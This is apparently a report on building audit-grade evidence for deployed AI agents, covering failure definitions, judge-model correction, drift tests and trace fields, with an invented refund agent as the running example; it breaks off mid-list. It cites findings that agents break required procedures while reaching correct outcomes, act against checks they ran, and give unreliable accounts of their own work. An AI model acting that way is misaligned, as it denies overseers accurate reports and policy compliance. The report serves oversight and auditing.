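# From monitoring to audit evidence for deployed AI agents: baselines, drift tests and record retention

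## What audit evidence is and why monitoring data falls short of it

Audit evidence for an AI agent is the records and figures that someone outside the operating company can use to check a claim about what the agent did. A common claim is that the agent still works as it did when the company approved it. Companies that run agents already hold large amounts of data about them, but they collect most of it to keep a service running, and an outsider can seldom use it to test the claim. This is often because nobody set a baseline period, someone has overwritten the spreadsheet with the agent's grades, or half the log has expired. Producing audit evidence takes some software engineering, some statistics and a few established practices from financial auditing.

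### Agents, telemetry and traces

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, e-mail or payments. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint paper from the US standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, gives the current official US definition, which is similar. Under that definition, an agent typically combines at least one generative model with "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. The agencies write "SI agent" because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026).

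In this invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer asks for money back, the agent looks up the order, reads the shop's written refund policy, decides, and then makes the payment or sends a refusal. For large sums, it first asks an employee to approve.

The refund agent emits telemetry, which is data that a running system produces about itself, such as events, timings, errors and costs. A trace is narrower and more useful. It is the ordered record of one agent run, with its inputs, model calls, tool calls, approvals and result. The links between entries matter as much as the entries. *A^2E* (2026), which describes an auditing engine for agents, represents a run as related activities, each tied to the operation that started it, whereas an ordinary log is a flat sequence of lines. A flat log of the refund agent shows that an employee approved something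 at 14:01 and that a payment left at 14:02, but a trace also shows whether the approval was for that payment.

### Monitoring and audit evidence

Monitoring is for people who want to know whether something is wrong now. For example, the Australian Government's technical standard for agents requires agencies to watch their agents continuously, which may include checking for goal drift, broken rules, failed tool calls, unexpected behaviour, and high token use or latency. The standard also recommends a "control tower", a central layer that can include live dashboards. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring likewise serves to detect mistakes and unauthorised actions, then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

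People who work this way can tolerate errors and gaps in their data. An engineer closes a false alert, and the next log line will probably make up for a missing one. Once the fault is gone, the data have little further use, and storing them costs money.

An outside reviewer who arrives months later has to verify a claim about the past without taking the operator's word for it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an e-mail and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the e-mail disclosed information it should not have. The paper argues that in most deployed systems nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who or what was responsible, because the tools often miss retries, approvals and hand-overs between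 agents, and seldom protect the records against silent changes. It is a position paper and gives no count of operators to support "most". The example does not depend on that count, since every monitoring dashboard could have shown normal readings on the day the agent sent the e-mail.

Nian and colleagues call the missing property auditability and divide it into five dimensions, from recoverable actions to the integrity of the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during and after a run.

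Labelling monitoring logs as audit records does not make them audit evidence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual practice as treating audit as a log stream with a compliance tag. The paper defines evidence as having a fixed structure, being complete, revealing any later alteration, and allowing reconstruction when some information is missing. Few operators will achieve all of this for every run, but a more modest definition is enough to work with. Audit-grade evidence, in this sense, consists of records and figures that let an outsider recompute a stated claim and check that nobody altered or omitted anything.

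The same trace can serve both monitoring and audit. Whether it counts as audit evidence depends on facts that monitoring teams rarely write down, such as how the run was sampled, who could edit the record, and which version of the agent produced it.

### The tests that auditors apply

Financial auditors have always had to work from records written by the company under audit, and they have rules for doing so. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of US listed companies, sets out its rules on evidence in *AS 1105*. For claims outside the accounts, such as a refund agent's error rate, the international counterpart is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). That standard is still in use, and amendments from IAASB (2026) on the use of outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after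 15 December 2026. Neither board wrote its rules with AI agents in mind, so they apply here only by analogy, though the analogy is close.

Both boards require evidence that is sufficient and appropriate, and they define appropriate evidence as relevant and reliable.

**Sufficiency** refers to the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a wrong figure is higher, and less when the evidence is of better quality. Both boards add that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. This rules out much telemetry. Nobody can tell from ten million response times whether the refunds followed the policy.

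**Relevance** is how the evidence bears on the claim, which depends partly on the direction of the error being tested for. PCAOB asks whether a test looks for overstatement or understatement. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the shop reports too few failures. Re-checking the cases that the shop marked as failures cannot confirm this, because it cannot raise the count. The reviewer has to re-grade cases marked correct and look for cases that were never logged.

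**Reliability** depends on where the evidence comes from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above the company's own records, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above converted copies. The IAASB gives a similar list but warns of exceptions, such as an outside source who does not know the subject. Telemetry is usually weak by these criteria because the operator produces it, stores it on servers it controls, and hands over an export that a pipeline has already filtered and summarised.

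Under AS 1105, an auditor may rely on company data after testing their accuracy and completeness, or the controls over both, and checking that they are detailed enough for the purpose. A similar rule covers electronic information that the company received from elsewhere and gave to the auditor, which for an agent could include the model vendor's usage records. The auditor must learn how the information reached the company, and test either whether the company modified it or whether the controls over its handling work.

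Under AS 1105, auditors may examine items because they look suspicious or unusual, but they may not project the results to the whole population. The same limit applies to monitoring alerts, which also select runs that look suspicious or unusual. If 30 of 50 flagged refund runs turn out to be wrong, the shop has 30 decisions to correct, but it needs a random sample of all its refund runs to estimate its overall error rate.

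IAASB's standard also requires that the claim be measured against criteria, meaning benchmarks, that are available to the people who will rely on the result. "The agent performs well" has no criterion, whereas a reviewer can check "At most 5% of refund decisions broke the written policy in March" against the policy and find it false. The standard also separates the party responsible for the subject, the practitioner who examines it and the users who rely on the conclusion, and the practitioner cannot be either of the others. An operator's own compliance team can therefore prepare evidence but cannot replace the outside reviewer.

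Claims about agents nearly always cover a period, and IAASB notes that assurance over a period is generally harder to obtain than assurance at a single point in time. It also notes that the practitioner offers no view on whether a process will keep working. The claim that an agent still works can therefore mean, at best, that it worked until the last day in the records.

Neither board accepts staff assurances as enough on their own. If an engineer says nothing changed in April, a reviewer has reason to check that month's deployment history. Re-performance, in which the reviewer recalculates a reported figure from the underlying records, carries more weight than an assurance.

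### Drift and noise

The claim that an agent works as before means that it has not drifted. Drift is a real change over time in how a deployed system behaves or performs. Noise is variation in a measured figure that occurs even when the system has not changed. Some noise comes from the agent, which may handle the same request differently on two occasions. More comes from sampling, because a different random selection of cases would have contained a different number of failures.

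In this report, drift without a qualifier means change across weeks. Some researchers also use the word for an agent straying from its task during long use. *Agent Drift* (2026) found that this kind of drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions across 847 simulated workflows, but it had no production data. Either kind can occur without the other. An agent that strays from its task after 70 interactions may do so as often in June as in March, in which case its weekly failure rate stays flat. The refund agent's runs are short, but it could still make worse decisions in June because the vendor had updated the model.

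### What NIST heard from practitioners

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of how far current monitoring falls short of audit evidence. NIST published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside specialists, and the largest had 157 participants. In all, about 200 experts from outside government took part. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the remarks and excerpts by theme.

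Several of the problems attendees raised correspond to the auditors' tests. Attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds for how far a system may deviate before somebody has to act. Without a baseline, nobody can show that a system still performs as it did before. They found drift hard to detect, partly because they lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. One attendee said that recording uncertainty in monitoring results is extremely important and "in fact, ignored". Without that record, a reader cannot tell drift from noise. Logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure, so it is hard to show that they are complete. One attendee also shared the auditors' worry about sources, asking how anybody could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

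The list from Rao and colleagues is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but poor evidence of how common each difficulty is. They present the findings as a record of expert views, and nobody measured how many operators lack a baseline. The organisers took notes but made no recordings. Compliance monitoring, the category closest to auditing, made up a relatively small share of the remarks and excerpts. The questions the attendees left open included "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?"

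Official guidance has not caught up since. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November 2026 bulletin on a later workshop with more than 400 participants, still listed monitoring and evidence collection among activities for future work.

### Has the refund agent got worse?

The invented refund agent handles 4,000 cases a week. Each week the shop draws 400 of them at random, and people grade every one. A failure is a refund decision that breaks the written policy, whether by paying or by refusing. The shop uses the agent's measured behaviour in the first eight weeks after approval as its baseline for comparing later periods. A later week had more failures.

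| Period (invented data) | Cases handled | Cases graded | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, eight weeks | 32,000 | 3,200 | 128 | 4.0% |
| Later week | 4,000 | 400 | 24 | 6.0% |

An average baseline week had 16 failures in its sample, so the later week had eight more. If the sample rates held for all cases, the shop went from about 160 wrong decisions a week to about 240. The operations manager wants to know whether to switch the agent off, and the reviewer wants to know whether the shop may still state that the agent works as it did at approval. Both need to know whether the agent has got worse or the later week's 400 cases just happened to include more failures.

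The figures alone are not enough to answer the question, and the reviewer also doubts their accuracy. The graders may have become stricter, the agent's instructions may have changed in week five of the baseline, or some awkward cases may never have reached the pool the shop sampled.

The measure comes first because a failure rate has no meaning until the shop has decided what counts as a failure and established how reliably people or software can recognise one. Next come records from which somebody else can recompute the rate, then the baseline and the smallest change it could reveal. Only then is it worth putting a margin of error on each new weekly or monthly rate and setting up a test that the shop can repeat all year without frequent false alarms. When the test confirms a change, the shop has to find the cause. Later sections explain how to protect the records against alteration and how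 long to keep them, including whatever the law requires. The shop must settle both before the agent handles its first baseline case, since a seal added in week nine cannot show that nobody edited the records from week two. The outside reviewer comes last and works back from the reported rate to the individual runs.

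## Choosing what to measure and how to grade it

It is harder than it sounds to turn "the agent follows the refund policy" into a count with a denominator and a limit. Rao and colleagues report that attendees at the NIST workshops said they were often unsure what to monitor.

### A written definition

For the invented refund agent, the definition could read as follows.

| Part of the definition | Refund agent (invented) |
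|---|---|
| Event counted | A payment or refusal that breaks version 3 of the written policy, including a large payment without an employee's approval |
| Denominator | All refund cases closed in the week |
| Population | Real customer requests by web chat and e-mail |
| Exclusions | Test accounts, and requests that the customer withdrew before a decision |
| Unit of observation | One order, with all its messages, retries and payments |
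| Acceptable limit | 5% |

The measured event has to cover both refusing when the agent should act and acting when it should refuse. Otherwise an agent could score perfectly by refusing everybody. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench covers both errors by mixing tasks where the agent must refuse with tasks where it must act.

Graders also need to know what in a trace proves a breach. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, uses "rule cards" for this. Each card cites a rule and states when it applies, what the agent must do, what evidence the trace should contain and how to check it. A card for the refund agent's approval rule would require the trace to show an approval for the same order and amount, logged before the payment.

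The choice of denominator can greatly change a figure. In 466 of the 840 benchmark runs, the agent reached the right result but broke the required process. That is 55% of all runs, but 80% of the runs with the right result.

The unit of measurement matters because a policy can cover several steps together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check and still break the policy, because each check covers only one step. Suppose the refund agent needs approval above $200 and pays $450 on one order in three instalments of $150 without approval. Grading each payment separately would record three correct payments and miss the breach, which appears only when the order is graded as a whole.

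Excluding runs can hide failures, because the runs that time out may include some of the agent's worst. Yu and colleagues reran a task only when the network failed, and they kept the runs in which an agent used up its allowance of messages or tool calls.

The shop should settle and date all six parts before it sees any data. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 submit forms itself and graded the same 120 runs under two lists of rules. The pass rate was 0.83% under the list that penalised direct submission and 18.33% without those checks. Either list may be reasonable, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the pass rate they prefer. When the policy itself changes, the shop can issue a new version of the definition and grade one week under both versions.

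### Cheap stand-ins

Counting policy breaches requires somebody to read runs. Operators therefore often watch figures that their systems produce anyway.

| Measure | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy breaches | People or a judge model grade a sample | The result depends on the graders |
| Outcome failures | Payment and order records | A right result can hide a broken procedure |
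| Human overrides | The approval queue | The count falls if employees approve without reading |
| Tool errors | Telemetry | A tool can work perfectly while the agent ignores its answer |
| Cost, time and tokens | Bills and telemetry | Cheap, fast runs can be wrong |

Outcome failures are the measure closest to the claim, but they can miss most breaches. Across the seven models Yu and colleagues tested, 69% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 14% of all runs did so through a compliant process. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on an older version of τ²-bench and found that 27–78% of the reported successes concealed violations. Both studies used simulated customers and relied partly on judge models, and CXBench fails a run for a single missed requirement of any severity. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for a live agent, but both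 studies show that outcomes alone overstate an agent's performance.

Speed and cost are even worse indicators of quality. Cao and colleagues timed GPT-5 at 124–147 seconds per task and the other two models at 26–50 seconds, yet GPT-5 had the highest success rate in both retail and airline tasks. In retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking made the fewest tool calls and had the lowest success rate.

A low count of tool errors is no more reassuring. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long workplace manuals, reports that agents often run a required check and then act against its result. One agent looked up who had sent an approval and concluded that it was the finance controller, although the sender was a junior analyst. The paper also found that the agent's own account of its work was the least reliable part of the record, so the refund agent's closing summary should not count as evidence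 that it followed the policy.

Human overrides reflect real judgement, but only on the cases that employees see. If the refund shop raises its approval limit from $200 to $500, overrides will fall even though the agent decides as before.

### Drawing runs to grade

For the weekly random sample, a program can draw 400 of the 4,000 closed cases, giving each the same chance of selection. If the shop keeps the full list and the random seed (the number that determines which cases the program picks), a reviewer can repeat the draw.

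A simple random sample may contain few of the cases that matter most. If 400 of the 4,000 refunds are large, a random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of them. The shop could instead use stratified sampling, which divides the cases into groups and draws at random within each, and grade 200 large refunds and 200 small ones. If graders find 26 failures among the large refunds and six among the small, the failure rates are 13% and 3%. Dividing all 32 failures by 400 would give 8%, which is too high because large refunds make up half the sample but only a tenth of the cases. The correct estimate weights each group's rate by its share of cases, which gives 0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 3% = 4.0%.

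*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, an open-source library that supports five other designs. Whichever design the shop uses, it has to record each case's chance of selection, because nobody can calculate the weights later without it.

Grading only complaints gives a biased failure rate because customers do not complain at random. Suppose the agent gets 160 of 4,000 cases wrong: 100 wrongful refusals and 60 wrongful payments. The shop receives 200 complaints, 60 from customers the agent wrongly refused and 140 from customers it rightly refused. The failure rate among complaints is 30%, while the true rate is 4%, and none of the complaints are about wrongful payments. If a new complaint button brings in complaints from 200 more rightly refused customers, the rate among complaints halves to 15% even though the agent has not changed. As with flagged runs, the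 shop should count a complaint in the failure rate only if the random draw also selects that case.

### People and judge models as graders

Software can check some rules on every run, such as whether an approval came before a payment. A judge model, which is a language model used to grade another system's output, can assess wording, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise. In CXBench, the software checks caught 137 of the 466 runs that had the right outcome but a faulty process, and only the judge model caught the other 329.

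The shop can test a judge model only against human grades, so it has to settle those grades first. Two people can grade the same cases without seeing each other's marks, and a third can resolve disagreements under a written procedure. If the graders all misread the policy in the same way, later calculations will not correct the error.

Simple agreement between judge and humans is a poor test when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 4%, a judge that passed every run would agree with people 96% of the time and find nothing. Two separate figures are more informative:

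- **Sensitivity** is the share of real failures that the judge flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of correct runs that the judge passes.

Yu and colleagues compared their judge with an expert on 120 runs, and the two agreed on 88%. The judge flagged 83 of the 93 runs that the expert had marked as failures (89% sensitivity) and passed 23 of the 27 that the expert had marked as correct (85% specificity). These figures may be too favourable because the team had used the same runs to refine the judge. Even if they are accurate, a judge with these error rates would flag about 18% of the refund agent's runs if 4% were true failures, and four in five of the flags would be wrong.

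### Correcting the judge's rate

The refund shop's invented judge is better, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. In an ordinary week it grades all 4,000 runs and flags 240, or 6%. Those flags mix real failures with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

**corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

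For the refund agent this is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.82, or about 3.7%. The agent made about 146 wrong decisions. The judge caught 124 of them and also flagged 116 correct runs. A manager who compared the judge's raw 6% with the human-graded baseline of 4% would wrongly conclude that the error rate had risen.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They measure the rate of correct answers instead of failures, so their "sensitivity" is what the shop calls specificity. They also show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The shop's judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below about 17% and understates it when the true rate is higher. It also understates changes, so a real rise of 2 percentage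 points appears as 1.6.

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because the shop estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a limited set of human-graded runs, called the calibration set. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repetitions. The table shows the results of applying the standard large-sample formula to the refund agent.

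| How the shop estimates the week's rate (invented data) | Estimate and approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge, with error rates known exactly | 3.7% ± 0.9 points |
| Judge, calibrated on 3,200 human-graded runs | 3.7% ± 1.2 points |
| Judge, calibrated on 400 human-graded runs | 3.7% ± 2.3 points |
| No judge; people grade 400 random runs and find 15 failures | 3.75% ± 1.9 points |

With 400 human grades, the shop would learn more by using them directly than by calibrating this judge with them. Having the judge grade more runs would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate.

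### Certifying a limit

Often the reviewer wants to know only whether the failure rate is below the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses a small human-graded set and a large judge-graded one. The test assumes that the system fails too often and certifies it only if the data contradict that assumption.

The test first calculates what share of runs the judge would flag if the agent were exactly at the limit. For the refund agent, a true rate of 5% corresponds to 7.1% of runs flagged. The test then lowers this threshold to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. If the shop calibrated its judge on 400 runs, the threshold falls to about 5.4%, and the 6% of runs flagged that week is too high to certify. With 3,200 calibration runs, the threshold is about 6.2%, so the same flags from the same judge pass.

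Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when the judge-based test detects an acceptable system more often than a test on the human grades alone. With a true failure rate of 3.7% and a limit of 5%, the refund shop doesn't meet that condition and should ignore its judge, though a judge with 99% specificity would be worth using. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the method kept the rate of wrongful certifications at about the intended 5%, and with good judges it outperformed human-only testing. The guarantee relies on approximations that become less precise when failures are rare, as they are for the refund agent. Feng and colleagues also warn against choosing a judge on the same runs that calibrate it.

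### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's failure rate on all runs more directly, by subtracting the judge's average error on the runs that people also graded. Suppose people grade 400 of the week's runs and find 15 failures, or 3.75%, while the judge flags 25 of the same runs, or 6.25%. The judge's rate on those runs is 2.5 points too high, so the estimate for the week is the judge's overall rate of 6.0% minus 2.5 points, or 3.5%.

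PPI++ refines this method by adding a weight that sets how much the judge contributes, with zero ignoring the judge entirely. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the judge is biased. By the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), plain PPI gives the refund agent an interval of about ±1.9 points, no better than human grading alone, while the best weight narrows it to about ±1.5. Feng and colleagues found that PPI usually outperformed their own test, especially with poor judges, but they prefer a method that shows how the judge errs.

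PPI still needs enough human grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse than ordinary methods when there are very few labels, and its software requires at least 15 labelled items. That minimum is far too low for the refund agent, because at a 4% failure rate, a sample of 15 runs will more often than not contain no failures. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most PPI methods also assume that the sampling plan does not depend on earlier results. If graders choose which runs to check based on what they found in earlier ones, they break that assumption, and the shop needs a method designed for adaptive sampling.

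### When the agent or the judge changes

Calibrating the judge once, on the 3,200 baseline runs, and reusing the result all year works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the vendor updates the agent's model and the new mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 85% to 60%. If the true failure rate rises from 3.7% to 5.0%, the judge flags 5.9% of runs. The old correction converts this to an estimated failure rate of 3.5%, so the reported rate falls even though the true rate has risen.

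*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a severe case on biology exam questions. One model, Gemma 3, was actually 4.8 points more accurate than another, Qwen 2.5. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and a correction that assumed equal error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate calibration for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap, at about 14 points. Fiedler advises weaker claims when a judge performs this badly, and asks authors to report sensitivity, specificity and the calibration design with every corrected rate. For the refund shop, separate calibration means grading some new runs by hand in every period it compares with the baseline.

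Changing the judge also makes new scores incomparable with old ones, even if the new judge is better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a grader of research proposals and kept everything else fixed. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed. When Yu and colleagues swapped judges on identical runs, the overall pass rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%, but one agent's pass rate rose from 21.7% to 28.3%.

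A vendor may also update a hosted judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge regrade a fixed set of human-graded "anchor" items at intervals. Since the items and their human grades stay the same, any shift in the judge's marks on them comes from the judge. When the shop deliberately replaces its judge, it should have the new one grade the old human-graded runs and recalculate the baseline before comparing periods.

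### The case for one combined score

Managers often ask for a single number that summarizes several measures. *Agent Drift* proposes one, the Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve components. Each component is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability.

| Category | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, reasoning paths, confidence |
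| Tool usage | 0.25 | Choice, order and settings of tools |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, hand-overs, division of roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length, new error types, human interventions |

The index covers windows of 50 interactions, and drift counts as detected when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The index has some appeal as an alarm because it draws on many signals, several of which need no human grading.

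The index is poor evidence for the refund claim. None of its twelve components measures the rate of wrong decisions. The paper calls human intervention the ultimate drift indicator, but that component carries only a third of its category's weight. If it fell from 1 to 0 and everything else stayed perfect, the index would drop from 1.00 to 0.93. Even if the whole behavioural category fell to zero, the index would be 0.80, still above the alarm threshold. Yet a harmless change to the agent's phrasing and tool order could lower the score. The refund agent also works alone, so a quarter of the index has nothing to measure.

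The paper's figures on how common drift is also come from simulation rather than deployed systems, so they do not support the index either. The paper reports drift in 53% of financial-analysis workflows, 40% of compliance workflows and 32% of enterprise-automation workflows by 500 interactions. The simulation's own settings determined what counted as a correct answer. The paper also reports that drifting systems needed about three times as many human interventions, but interventions are part of the index that labels a system as drifting, so some of that link follows from how drift is defined.

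Averages also hide rare, serious failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics and averages most of them, but keeps safety out of the overall score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise found that an overall score missed drift concentrated in particular dimensions.

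The refund shop can report its policy-breach rate as the main figure and separately count large payments made without approval, with a limit of zero. Software can check all 4,000 cases each week for these payments, so the count doesn't need a sample or a judge.

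## Recording agent runs so that figures can be recomputed

To check the refund shop's failure rate, a reviewer has to reconstruct individual decisions to see whether they were graded correctly, then recalculate the rate from the full list of cases. These two tasks need different fields, and the shop has to record both sets while the agent runs because it can seldom recover them later.

### Fields for a single decision

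The benchmark *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether agents' records can explain a particular decision. It sorts an investigator's questions into eight families, which the table applies to the invented refund agent.

| Question | What to record for a refund run |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | Run identifier, agent name and version, time of each step |
| On whose authority? | Delegation chain; each approval with its employee, order and amount |
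| What did the agent try, and what happened? | Tool arguments and results, retries, blocked attempts |
| Which rule applied? | Version of the refund policy, approval limit |
| What was the decision based on? | The messages, order data and policy text that the agent saw |
| What did the run touch? | Order, customer and payment numbers |
| Which set-up was running? | Model and prompt versions, tool definitions, sampling and reasoning settings |
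| How well can someone verify the record? | Protection against later changes, such as signatures |

The delegation chain lists everyone and everything that passed on authority, from the person who started the task to the component that acted. Operators easily lose it, and according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, existing policy engines typically keep only the most recent caller in the chain.

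Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how much randomness there is in the model's output. Reasoning settings control how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Recording these settings helps to explain a change in behaviour, but a reviewer who reruns the agent with them still can't expect the same answer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open-source standard for telemetry, describes a fixed random seed only as making the same result more likely. To re-perform a calculation, a reviewer therefore has to start from the recorded outputs.

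### Fields for a rate

To rebuild a weekly rate, the reviewer needs an entry for every case, including the ones nobody graded. Each entry should give:

- whether the case counts towards the denominator, and the reason for any exclusion
- its chance of selection, and whether the draw selected it
- the grade, the grader and the date
- the version of the failure definition and, for a judge model, the versions of its model and prompt.

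Anyone can then count 24 failures among 400 graded cases and get the shop's failure rate of 6.0%. If a grader later changes a mark, the shop should add a new entry and keep the old one. Otherwise the reviewer cannot reproduce the figure the shop first published.

### One refund run

In this invented run, a customer wants a $240 refund for a pair of headphones. The header records the run number (88214), agent version 2.3, prompt version 14, the version of the model that answered, temperature 0, medium reasoning and policy version 3. It also records the delegation chain, from the refund manager to the agent to the payment tool.

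| Step | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:02 | Run starts | Customer 310 asks to return order 5521 |
| 2 | 14:00:05 | Order lookup | Order 5521: $240, delivered 18 days ago |
| 3 | 14:00:09 | Policy lookup | Refunds within 30 days; approval above $200 |
| 4 | 14:00:14 | Payment blocked | $240, order 5521: no approval on file |
| 5 | 14:00:15 | Approval requested | $240, order 5521 |
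| 6 | 14:06:40 | Approval given | Employee 17, order 5521, $240 |
| 7 | 14:06:43 | Payment attempt | $240, order 5521, payment key 901: timed out |
| 8 | 14:06:50 | Payment retry | Same key: paid, ledger entry 7730 |
| 9 | 14:06:54 | Message sent | Customer told of the refund |
| 10 | 14:06:55 | Run ends | 10 events written |

A separate entry for the grade shows that the case had a 10% chance of selection and was selected, and that grader 4 marked it correct under version 1 of the definition.

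Suppose the approval software never logs the amount, and step 6 reads only "Employee 17, order 5521". The reviewer can still see who approved the refund, when, and for which order. But the shop's approval form lets employees reduce the sum, so nobody can tell whether employee 17 approved $240 or $140. The amount in step 5 does not help, because it is only what the agent requested.

The same gap affects every large refund, about 400 a week. Without the approved amounts, the shop cannot support its count of large payments made without approval, and software that treats a missing amount as a match will report zero such payments every week. The shop should report the cases it cannot decide as a separate figure.

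### Five dimensions of an auditable record

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule cannot be decided from a record if a field needed to check it is missing from every recorded step that could help decide it, however many other events the operator logged. A record that contains all the required fields may still not be enough, since a complete approval entry may belong to another order.

The proposition belongs to one of their five dimensions, policy checkability. Each dimension has two measures.

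| Dimension | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Average share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record shows | Total length of the phases it misses |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide | Time from a violation to when the record reveals it |
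| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete delegation chain | Average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from none to signed records | Time needed to verify the record |

The damaged refund record shows why one score is not enough. All eight actions between the start and end markers are in the record, so action coverage is 100%. If an approval needs four fields (employee, time, order and amount), losing the amount leaves 75% of them. The other seven actions are complete, so average field completeness is 97%. But if the policy contains three rules that software can check, it can now check only two of them from this record, and the third is the rule that protects the largest payments.

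Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes retries, blocks, approvals and hand-overs. Without step 4 in the refund record, the agent would appear to have asked for approval before it tried to pay. In fact, it tried to pay first and a control stopped it. The grade for the case might be the same either way, but a reviewer would want to know how often the shop depends on that control.

The paper defines a run as auditable when it meets a threshold on each of seven measures. Three other measures describe chain length, delay and effort. Nian and colleagues do not say where to set the thresholds, and they have not yet audited a deployed system on all five dimensions. The framework also covers only rules that software can check from recorded fields.

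### The evidence on missing records

Nian and colleagues argue that public agent software often lacks the basic security that trustworthy records depend on. They cite a scan by their own program, Agent Audit, which analysed the source code of six open-source projects without running it. The projects included the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model.

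The scan is weak evidence about record-keeping, because whether a tool checks its input does not determine whether it logs its calls. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When the team scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with a later version of the program, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Nian and colleagues call the survey a proxy, and it covers no commercial systems.

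Implicit execution tracing is a method for recovering information about an agent run after the logs are gone. It slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, much like a watermark. An auditor who has the verification registry can later estimate from the final text which agent wrote which part. In tests on groups of four to six agents arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or word fragments) to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages with a similarity score of 0.91–0.95. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, attribution accuracy was only 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for the other methods tested.

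This method would be a poor substitute for logs. The operator has to turn it on before the run, and the tests did not include deliberate attempts to erase the signal. It can show who wrote a passage but not what an employee approved. The refund agent works alone, so its reviewer would learn almost nothing from the method.

### When a trace exists but cannot answer the question

A tempting shortcut is to check that a trace exists and has the right format. Solozobov tested this shortcut on 64 synthetic cases, each of which recorded one decision in one of eight formats, such as provenance graphs, delegation tokens or tool-firewall logs. Each format had one intact case and seven damaged ones. The damage consisted of:

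- removing evidence about delegation, policy or versions (three separate cases)
- making the identities in the record conflict
- dropping links between entries
- keeping only the final action
- keeping only documents written afterwards.

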